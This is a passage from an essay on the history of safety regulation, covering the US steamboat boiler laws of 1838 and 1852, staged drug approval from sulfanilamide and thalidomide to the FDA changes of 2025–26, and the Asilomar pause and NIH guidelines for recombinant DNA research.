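The committee had some reason for doubt because engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded. Some blamed careless crews. Others thought that water inside the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, or that fresh water flashed into steam on hot metal and drove up the pressure.

In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, decided to test these theories. The Treasury, which was studying explosions at the request of Congress, offered to pay for the experiments, and the Institute proposed a budget of $1,500. According to Langlois and colleagues, historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, carried out the experiments, which included blowing up test boilers in a quarry.

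The team showed that water did not decompose in the boiler. Injecting water into a boiler full of hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and more water lowered it further. The team also proved that a boiler could explode violently without any sudden rise in pressure. This finding mattered most in practice, because it meant that a working safety valve could not protect a boiler whose iron was too thin or too hot, and that inspectors would have to examine the boiler itself.

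Bache gave Congress a draft bill in 1836. It specified which metals boilermakers could use and how thick the plates had to be, and it required a hydrostatic test at three times the working pressure. Inspectors fill the boiler with water and pump up the pressure, so that a weak boiler leaks or splits without a blast of steam. France had regulated boilers since 1823, and the Institute's journal had printed translations of the French rules.

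The knowledge spread slowly on the rivers. The Institute's report had a separate print run of only 500 copies, and some steamboat engineers had trained for as little as three months.

### The Act of 1838

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and that July Congress passed a law that left out nearly all of Bache's technical proposals. Owners had to have their hulls inspected once a year and their boilers twice, but inspectors only had to judge whether a boiler was "fit for use". Federal district judges appointed the inspectors, and owners paid them five dollars for each certificate.

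The Act otherwise relied on punishment and lawsuits. Officers whose negligence killed someone could face manslaughter charges, and courts were to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner showed that there was none.

Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, collected complaints about the Act for a report to the Senate in 1848. The judges who appointed inspectors often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people they chose. Because inspectors competed for fees and boats travelled long distances, a captain could look for the most lenient inspector. Few people understood both hulls and boilers, yet the Act assumed that one inspector could judge both. In ten years the government brought only 18 prosecutions and won nine convictions, and six of those convicted had their penalties wholly or partly remitted. The Act's requirement to open safety valves whenever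 a boat stopped may even have caused some explosions.

Congress was slow to correct these faults. In 1843 it ordered another study of boiler strength, asking whether hydrostatic pressure was the best test and what pressure limits were proper, although Bache had proposed answers seven years earlier.

### Why effective rules took so long

The historian John Burke argued in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) that the delay occurred because Americans accepted federal help for industry but opposed federal restrictions, until the deaths on steamboats changed their minds. Mashaw agrees that the steamboat laws were a new kind of federal regulation but finds little evidence that constitutional doubts delayed them. The Supreme Court had recognised federal power over navigation in 1824, and the 1832 committee raised the constitutional question only briefly.

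If Mashaw is right, Congress had the legal authority all along. But political support rose after each disaster and then faded, and no officials could judge a boiler's safety and keep a dangerous boat at the dock. The public had seen the effects since the 1820s, and scientists understood the main causes by 1836, but nobody had an effective way to stop an unsafe boat until 1852. The pacing problem explains little of this delay, because the western engine had reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s.

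### The Act of 1852

The new Act adopted much of what Bache had recommended, though it set the test pressure at one and a half times the working pressure, half of what he had proposed. It required stamped iron plates and a second safety valve in a locked case. No passenger steamboat could get its papers until it complied.

Mashaw thinks the new administrative system mattered more than the technical rules. The government now paid inspectors a salary, and separate inspectors examined hulls and boilers. They could board a boat without notice, and they licensed its engineers and pilots. If they refused or revoked a licence, they had to give written reasons, and the applicant could appeal. Inspectors in one district could not cancel repairs ordered in another, so owners could no longer avoid repairs by going to a more lenient inspector elsewhere.

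Nine supervising inspectors, who met as a board at least once a year, wrote and revised rules for the service. They began this work before most of the Act took effect, and by March 1853 local inspectors in Cincinnati had suspended pilots for breaking the board's new rules on signalling in fog. The board also reported that supposedly fire-retardant paints had failed in tests. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats the Evans safety guard, a device the Treasury introduced, as a failure.

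The Act also exempted ferries, tugs, towboats and all steamers under 150 tons, as Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* noted in 1853. The board could change its own rules but not the statute, and by 1860 Congress had passed none of the amendments the board proposed.

### How much the law contributed

The inspectors reported 1,571 deaths on the western rivers in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the earlier figure is halved, deaths still fell by about 60 per cent while traffic was growing.

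Langlois and colleagues challenged John Burke's account of a failed free market. They compared explosions after 1852 with a prediction based on the earlier trend, the age of the fleet and the crowding on boats. They found that the 1838 Act had no detectable effect, but that after 1852 explosions per person-mile were about 65 per cent lower than expected. Their projection implies about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860 without the law, compared with the 47 that occurred. The gap narrowed over time. In 1853, 22 explosions were expected and 5 occurred, while in 1860, 10 were expected and 6 occurred. On these figures, safety was already improving, and the law brought that improvement forward by several years.

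Their paper is a first draft, and one of its tests contains an arithmetic error, but the corrected result still shows a break around 1852. A more serious problem is that boats were adopting better equipment at about the same time. A separately driven pump, known as the "doctor", kept water flowing to the boilers at landings. Glass gauges made the water level easier to read, and wrought iron replaced cast iron at the ends of boilers. Comparing the years before and after 1852 cannot fully separate the effects of these changes from those of the inspectors' work. But explosions on the western rivers fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, the first year the rules applied there, and new equipment would probably have spread more gradually. The law also sped up the adoption of steam gauges.

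Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. Commissioner Burke's report, issued in 10,000 copies in 1849, brought the Franklin Institute's findings to many more readers. But when the economists moved the assumed turning point to 1848 or 1850, they found no significant break. Research may have contributed to the long decline, but it does not explain the sudden drop.

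The case for leaving safety to owners, insurers and the courts rests mainly on that long decline. Engineers and mechanics had made travel much safer per mile before any effective regulation. Ownership also became more concentrated, which gave each owner more reason to train and supervise a crew. Commissioner Burke wanted to rely on stronger liability, insurers' safety requirements and licensed engineers.

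But liability and insurance had already been tried, with poor results. The 1838 Act made it easier to win damages, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay. Some informants told the commissioner that the harsh liability rule had driven responsible owners out of the business. By 1842, according to the historian Louis Hunter, insurers no longer covered losses from boiler explosions. After 1852, the board reported that insurers were more willing to cover boats that had passed inspection, which suggests that public inspection helped private insurance to work. Some western owners had asked for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have kept owners who hired qualified engineers from losing business to those who hired cheaper, untrained men.

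Inspection did not prevent the worst disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, killing at least 1,100 people, nearly twice as many as died in all the boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860. Most of the dead were Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. The boat carried several times its legal number of passengers because nobody enforced the limit. Design World points to low water in the boilers and a lack of uniform standards, but the 1852 Act had been in force for twelve years. In 1866 the U.S. Congress required additional safety valves and set an absolute limit of 150 pounds per square inch on working pressure.

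## New medicines: staged approval and what it costs

The steamboat law of 1852 kept a passenger boat at the dock until inspectors had passed its boilers. Drug laws apply the same principle, but while an inspector can test a boiler without hurting anyone, the only way to learn what a drug does to people is to give it to some of them. Regulators therefore have companies test a new drug on progressively larger groups, with a check on the evidence before each increase. This staged deployment limits how many people are at risk while doctors still know little about the drug. Utah has since adopted the method for AI systems that write prescriptions. The main drawback of staged deployment is delay, because patients can die waiting for a drug as well as from its side effects.

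### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug on cells and animals. These tests can show which organs the drug poisons and at roughly what dose, but species react differently. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, notes that mice, the usual animals for screening, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys. In the United States, the company then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to begin trials in people, and the agency has 30 days to review the plan. The typical figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*.

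| Stage | People | Length | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Tolerable doses and immediate side effects |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit, common side effects |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | Whether the drug works, less common side effects |
| After approval | Several thousand in formal studies, plus ordinary users | As long as the drug is on sale | Rare and delayed harms |

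About 70 per cent of drugs that enter phase 1 trials go on to phase 2, and about a third of those that enter phase 2 go on to phase 3. Phase 3 trials usually assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison such as a placebo, because many people get better or worse whatever they take. Even these trials tend to leave out pregnant women and patients with several illnesses, and most end before harms that develop slowly, such as cancer, could appear.

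### A side effect in one patient in 1,000

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, and the condition is otherwise so rare that a single case would arouse suspicion. Each patient has a 0.999 chance of escaping it, so the chance that all *n* patients in a trial escape is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, that figure must fall to 0.05:

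0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 patients.

Drug safety specialists use a shortcut that *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls the rule of 3. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*.

Companies often test a drug on fewer people than that. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a guideline agreed with European and Japanese regulators, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 treated for a year. Testing 1,500 people gives a 78 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of the liver failure. The drafters accepted this limit and did not expect trials to characterise harms rarer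 than 1 in 1,000.

In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) examined 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023, and counted how many people had taken each one before approval. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among 333 people is 28 per cent.

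Researchers may also see a case without being able to tell whether the drug caused it. If the side effect is a heart attack, some patients would have had one anyway. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to detect a rise from one heart attack per 1,000 patients to two, at the usual 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. Very few drug trials are that large, so regulators usually learn of such harms after the drug is on sale, if at all.

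### Sulfanilamide and the Act of 1938

In the 1930s American companies could legally sell a new drug without testing its safety. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. It sent out 633 shipments of the "elixir", which killed more than 100 people in 15 states that September and October, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

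The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the rest. They went through thousands of sales slips, and one salesman in Texas talked only after state authorities had jailed him. Officials and doctors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the drug only because an elixir was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If the company had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no legal power to seize it.

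A few animal tests would have exposed the poison, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent damaged kidneys. Congress had been arguing over a new drug law for years and passed one in 1938. It required companies to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug, and the agency could refuse if it was not satisfied that the drug was safe. If the agency did not object in time, the company could sell the drug.

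### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative with no serious risks. Doctors found that it also relieved morning sickness, and companies eventually marketed it in 46 countries. In late 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz in Germany and the obstetrician William McBride in Australia independently linked the drug to missing or shortened limbs in newborn babies.

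Doctors were slow to see the pattern partly because the drug harms an embryo only between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, so many women took it in pregnancy without ill effect. According to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, the drug harmed at least 10,000 children worldwide, some 5,000 of them West German. West Germany had a large drug industry and no effective drug law.

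The William S. Merrell Company applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* describes how she used the 1938 law. She found testimonials where she expected clinical data, and rejected the application as incomplete each time Merrell submitted it. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug. She then asked for proof that it did not harm a fetus, and Merrell eventually gave up seeking approval.

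The FDA identified 17 American births affected by thalidomide. At the West German rate, there would have been around 16,000, though Germans took an unusual amount of the drug. Few comparisons of strict and lax control are as clear as this one, because the same drug reached both countries within a few years.

But many Americans were still exposed to thalidomide. Merrell had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors as "investigational" samples. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that about 20,000 patients received them, at least 207 of whom were pregnant. Doctors did not have to keep records or follow up their patients, so *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, published by a group of survivors, argues that the official count of 17 cases is too low. The number of unrecorded cases is unknown, but it would have to be enormous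 for the American total to match West Germany's.

News of the near miss revived a stalled bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug prices and exaggerated advertising. The resulting 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA did not object in time. The agency gained authority over human trials, which it then divided into distinct phases, and patients in those trials had to give informed consent.

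Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, call the amendments a worse disaster than the drug. They argue that the new law would have done little to prevent the birth defects and has caused deaths for six decades by reducing the supply of useful medicines. They are right that Kelsey needed only the 1938 law to keep thalidomide off the market. A requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped the drug, because it did work as a sedative. But Americans received it through unsupervised trials, which the amendments did address. Their claim about deaths depends on how many good drugs the efficacy requirement kept from patients.

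### Peltzman's estimate

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) was the first serious attempt to measure how staged approval affects the introduction of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not previously sold) a year from 1951 to 1962, and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how much of the fall was due to the amendments, Peltzman built a simple model of drug development. He assumed that the stock of drug formulas companies want on the market depends on how many prescriptions people buy and how much they spend on doctors, and that each year companies close part of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have. Fitted to the years 1948 to 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the amendments.

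He estimated what patients had lost using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a product and what they did pay. Before the amendments, the drugs introduced in a given year produced a surplus of $42.6 million in their first year on the market, compared with $9.9 million after the amendments. Including later years, with future benefits discounted at 10 per cent, he put the loss at $300–400 million for each year of reduced innovation. Weaker price competition cost patients about another $50 million.

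He weighed this loss against the money patients saved by no longer buying useless drugs. He reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors gained experience with them, but before 1962 sales held up well over four years. Hospitals, where expert committees chose the drugs, at first bought less of the new products than other customers did, then caught up. Even his highest estimate of the savings, based on evaluations by the American Medical Association, was well below the loss. He concluded that the amendments had the effect of a 5–10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

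Peltzman's basic finding, that the flow of new drugs fell sharply after 1962, is secure, but the cause is less certain. His model rests on 15 annual observations, and introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model attributes that earlier fall to changes in demand, but it could have had other causes. Economists who later used British companies as a comparison found that research had become less productive there too, though the American decline was steeper. This suggests that regulation caused a large part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

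The estimate of waste is the weakest part of Peltzman's analysis. He assumed that doctors learn from experience whether a drug works. They often cannot, because patients recover on their own or respond to a placebo, which is why controlled trials exist. After the FDA and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the drugs sold before 1962, the FDA eventually judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Many of these were combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman's main calculation left out. His own data also show a possible improvement. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70, a difference that narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

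He also left drug safety out of this paper and covered it in separate work, which he said made the law look even worse. The 1973 article alone therefore shows the costs of the amendments but not their effect on safety, one of the main things they were meant to improve.

### Drug lag and the patients who waited

In the 1970s critics began to speak of a "drug lag", meaning that Americans got new medicines later than Europeans. According to figures from the pharmacologist William Wardell, which Peltzman used, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

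The argument against slow approval is strongest when the delayed drug prevents deaths. The death of a patient who would have lived if a heart drug had arrived two years earlier gets no publicity, and no official loses a job over it. But an official who approves another drug as harmful as thalidomide will be widely blamed. This imbalance gives a regulator a reason to be too cautious even if its staff are honest and competent. The critics' case does not depend on any particular estimate of deaths.

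Beta blockers, which slow the heart, are often used to illustrate the harm of slow approval. Wardell estimated in the 1970s that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year by preventing second heart attacks. Such estimates multiply the benefit seen in trials by the number of patients who might have taken the drug, so they depend on how quickly doctors would have adopted it. Practolol also turned out to damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its British manufacturer withdrew the tablets in 1975, after about five years on sale. Without practolol, some American patients died who would have been saved, but patients also avoided injuries that no trial had revealed. Other beta blockers had the benefit without these injuries, so delay in approving them is harder to justify.

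*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) adds an argument from off-label prescribing. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it for others without official proof that it works for those. If this lightly regulated market serves patients well, the efficacy requirement may be unnecessary. But every drug in that market has already been through safety testing for its first use, and thalidomide was recommended off-label to pregnant women. The comparison is relevant to whether regulators should demand proof of each use, but it provides little evidence about abolishing trials before sale.

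### AIDS and the loosening of the rules

People with AIDS drew attention to the harm that slow drug approval can do. In the mid-1980s most of them died within two years of diagnosis, so a phase 3 trial could last longer than its patients lived. In 1986 researchers stopped a trial of the drug AZT early, after 19 patients on placebo and one on AZT had died, and the FDA approved the drug in March 1987. Activists wanted other drugs to become available as quickly, and in October 1988 members of the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some of them learned enough about trial design to argue with the scientists as equals, and later sat on the committees that planned the research. Starting in 1989, thousands of patients received the experimental drug ddI while it was still in trials.

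In 1992 the FDA turned these exceptions into a standing procedure called accelerated approval. For a serious disease with few treatments, a company can win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a tumour may shrink before anyone can tell whether patients live longer. In return, the company must complete a confirmatory trial after the drug goes on sale, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

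A surrogate measure can improve without patients living longer. AIDS researchers relied on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. In the Concorde trial, which followed 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, those who took AZT at once had higher CD4 counts than those who waited until they fell ill. After three years, 92 per cent of those who took it at once and 94 per cent of those who waited were alive.

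Congress also passed a law in 1992 that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Much of the earlier delay had added no knowledge about the drugs, because applications had been waiting for someone to read them. But the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA economists disputed the data.

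Thalidomide came back in 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy, under a scheme with much finer controls than a ban. Doctors and patients had to register, and women had to use two forms of contraception and take monthly pregnancy tests.

In 2012 Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency and colleagues proposed going further with adaptive licensing, in which a regulator would first approve a drug for a small group with the greatest need, then widen or narrow the licence as evidence came in. The agency tested the idea in a pilot from 2014 to 2016. Critics doubted that officials could restrict a drug once patients depended on it, the problem Collingridge called entrenchment. The European Union already grants conditional approvals, which companies must renew each year while they gather more data. Bouwman and colleagues found that a median of 487 people had taken these medicines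 before approval.

### Unconfirmed benefits and late withdrawals

Accelerated approval works only if companies finish their confirmatory trials and regulators act on the results. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those approvals had at least one trial past its planned completion date. A later review of 46 cancer uses approved this way between 2013 and 2017 found that, after more than five years, 20 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life.

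Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows how long it can take to withdraw an approval. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011. In 2019, results from a trial of about 1,700 women showed that it did not work, and the agency proposed to withdraw it in 2020. The company contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. Officials could see that the drug had failed its trial and had the legal power to act, but the procedure was slow.

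Ordinary approvals have also failed. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A large trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among its users than among people taking an older painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, attributed the difference to a protective effect of the older drug. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial also found more heart attacks among users. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Because heart attacks are common, doctors treating individual patients had little chance of noticing the increase.

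Congress responded to both kinds of failure. In 2007 it gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes after approval. In 2022 it let the agency require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval, and simplified the process for withdrawing such approvals.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Since then, the FDA has mainly tried to speed up approval. In June 2025 it announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, which aim to cut review from the usual ten to twelve months to one to two. In July it began publishing the letters it sends when it declines to approve a drug, so that outsiders can see what was wrong with the application. In November its leaders described a new pathway for treatments tailored to one patient's genetic mutation, for which too few people could ever enrol in a conventional trial.

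In February 2026 the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior official, Vinay Prasad, announced that one main trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough for approval, instead of the traditional two. The agency had already accepted single trials for many cancer and rare-disease drugs. The change could make rare harms harder to detect before approval. If a company drops one trial without enlarging the other, and so tests 750 people instead of 1,500, its chance of seeing a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people falls from 78 to 53 per cent. In Europe, Bouwman and colleagues found that the median number of people tested per new medicine had already fallen from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards, partly because more new medicines are for narrow groups of patients. They also found that medicines later withdrawn, for whatever reason, had not been tested on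 significantly fewer people than the rest.

The gene therapy Elevidys shows the difficulties of the newer approach. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, and the FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023 because it raised the level of a protein. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal that autumn, but the FDA extended the approval in 2024 to patients who could no longer walk. Two teenagers in that group died of liver failure in 2025. When the FDA asked the manufacturer, Sarepta, to stop all shipments that July, the company refused at first but agreed within days. Shipments for patients who could walk resumed the same month, and in November the FDA limited the therapy to those patients and added its strongest warning. Doctors cannot remove a gene therapy after infusing it, whereas a pill clears the body within days or weeks after a patient stops taking it.

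## Recombinant DNA: a pause, then rules that loosened

Gene therapies such as Elevidys grew out of recombinant DNA, a technique for joining DNA from different organisms and copying it inside a living cell. When biologists developed it in the early 1970s, some of them feared that a bacterium could escape from a laboratory and multiply. Staged trials can limit the harm from a drug because it reaches only the people who take it, but they cannot limit this kind of harm. The biologists put off some of their own experiments before anyone was hurt. They later resumed work under strict rules, which officials relaxed as evidence accumulated.

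### The technique and the fears

The biochemist Maxine Singer, who helped lead the debate, described a typical experiment in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). Researchers start with a vector, a small piece of DNA that a cell copies separately from its own chromosome. The vector may be a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria carry, or the DNA of a virus. An enzyme cuts it and leaves "sticky" ends that pair with matching strands. The researchers cut DNA from another species, mix it with the vector and seal the joins with a second enzyme. They then put the combined molecule into a host cell, which copies the foreign genes along with the vector. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), researchers had by then put toad and fruit-fly genes into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

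*E. coli* was the usual host, which worried people because many strains live in the human gut. Dangerous bacteria might acquire antibiotic resistance, or harmless ones might pick up genes that cause cancer. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents, into *E. coli*, but held off after colleagues objected. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer was most concerned that an escape would be irreversible.

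### The 1974 letter and Asilomar

In June 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy formed a committee under Berg, which published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* in July 1974. The committee asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. David Baltimore, a biologist at MIT, later recalled of certain experiments that "we didn't want to see them done at all" (*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, Issues in Science and Technology).

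The committee also called for an international meeting, which took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work should go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* divided experiments into four levels of risk. At the lowest, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke at work. At the next, they also could not suck liquids into pipettes by mouth. The highest level required air locks, showers on leaving and treatment of exhaust air. The participants still ruled out some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes. They called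 the levels provisional, asked for them to be reassessed regularly, and accepted that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

### The guidelines of 1976

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing that the law did not require, and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

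The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier, so that each could make up for a failure of the other. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated facility like those used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment relied on hosts and vectors that survive poorly outside the laboratory, and it had three levels. EK1 paired standard vectors with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the host or vector genetically until no more than about one in 100 million copies of the vector's genes survived outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 required tests in animals to confirm this.

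| Source of the DNA put into *E. coli* K-12 | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Most plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Monkeys, apes or humans | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |

The table covers "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers chop up all of an organism's DNA and insert the fragments without knowing what each one does. With bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli*, such an experiment was unlikely to produce a combination that had not already occurred in nature. Primate DNA required the strictest containment because it might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. In January 1977 no EK3 system existed, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do shotgun experiments with adult primate tissue. Researchers who first purified a single harmless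 fragment could work one step lower on either the P or the EK scale.

Six classes of experiment remained prohibited, including work with the genes for botulinum toxin, the release of any altered organism into the environment, and cultures of more than ten litres that made harmful products.

### How the rules loosened

The guidelines called for a review at least once a year, but NIH had written no procedure for changing them. Fredrickson admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they needed revision within six months but stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. The delay was partly legal, because opponents sued under a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions. One suit sought to stop all recombinant research, and another to block an experiment meant to measure the risk.

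Much of the evidence for relaxing the rules came from specialists in infectious disease, whom the molecular biologists had barely consulted. A single dangerous gene is not enough to make a bacterium cause an epidemic. The bacterium must also settle in the body, compete with the microbes already there and spread to other people, and K-12 settles poorly. Experts reviewed what they knew about host bacteria like K-12 at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. At a public hearing that December, even the MIT biologist Jonathan King, who opposed the research, accepted that it was unlikely to cause an epidemic, according to the Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis (The Harvard Crimson, 1977).

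Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH ran the experiment that opponents had tried to block. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. In 1979 they reported that mice fed the live bacteria had not become infected. NIH had already revised its rules by then, so it had based the change mainly on older knowledge about K-12 and the judgement of infection experts.

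The new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and set out a procedure for further changes, including their eventual abolition. The government also widened the advisory committee, whose 14 new members included six non-biologists (Congressional Research Service, 1982). In January 1980 NIH lowered physical containment for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies. Revisions then came roughly every three months.

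Once a procedure existed, these rules were easier to change than the steamboat law of 1852, which Congress did not amend for years despite the inspectors' requests. Fredrickson had avoided formal regulations partly to keep the rules easy to change. But as guidelines, they bound only researchers with federal money. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none became law.

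### Why the pause held

The original pause lasted only seven months, from the letter to the conference, and several things made it easy to keep. Few laboratories had the enzymes and skills to do the work, and their leaders mostly knew one another. NIH paid for most of the American research, so anyone who ignored the letter risked offending the main source of grants. There was also little money to lose, because the technique had no practical application in early 1975. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit it, opened in 1976. The letter named particular experiments, so researchers could carry on with other work, and a breach would be fairly easy to recognise once someone published it.

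A single case cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, but events after Asilomar suggest that time was important. Fredrickson recalls that by the spring of 1976, only about a year after the conference, the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He risked a lawsuit by issuing the guidelines before finishing the environmental study, because he thought waiting would be worse.

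### What the scientists left out

Critics have long objected that the people who wanted to do the experiments decided which risks to discuss. The Asilomar participants considered only accidental harm from laboratories. Their statement does not deal with biological weapons, or with whether people should alter the genes of plants, animals and eventually humans. The narrow agenda probably helped them to agree in four days, but leaving out weapons was a serious omission, because in the 1970s the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

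Local governments reopened the discussion. On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on research at Harvard and MIT. A citizens' board met twice a week that autumn and questioned the scientists. The city's ordinance of February 1977 went beyond the federal rules by requiring a local biohazards committee and regular inspections. Many biotechnology companies later came to Cambridge. Issues in Science and Technology cites this as evidence that public oversight builds the trust that research needs. The companies would probably have come anyway because of the two universities, but the ordinance clearly did not deter them.

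Other critics think that the hazard was small from the start and that the rules wasted years of research. The evidence supports the first part of this claim for K-12, since laboratories later did the same experiments with much less containment and no epidemic followed. But this does not show that the pause was a mistake. Nobody had gathered that evidence in 1974, and seven months was a short time to spend finding out where to look. The objection is stronger against the thirty months after June 1976, when the evidence was accumulating and the rules hardly changed. Fredrickson allowed that people might one day regard the affair as an aberration, though he defended the decision to begin cautiously.

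About 300 scientists, policy specialists and others met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the first conference. The programme included biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms, so the meeting took up subjects the first conference had avoided. Participants also discussed synthetic cells, a field in which some biologists had just called for a new kind of restraint.

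### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, building proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. WHO notes that evolution could not produce one from existing life, but that a laboratory might.

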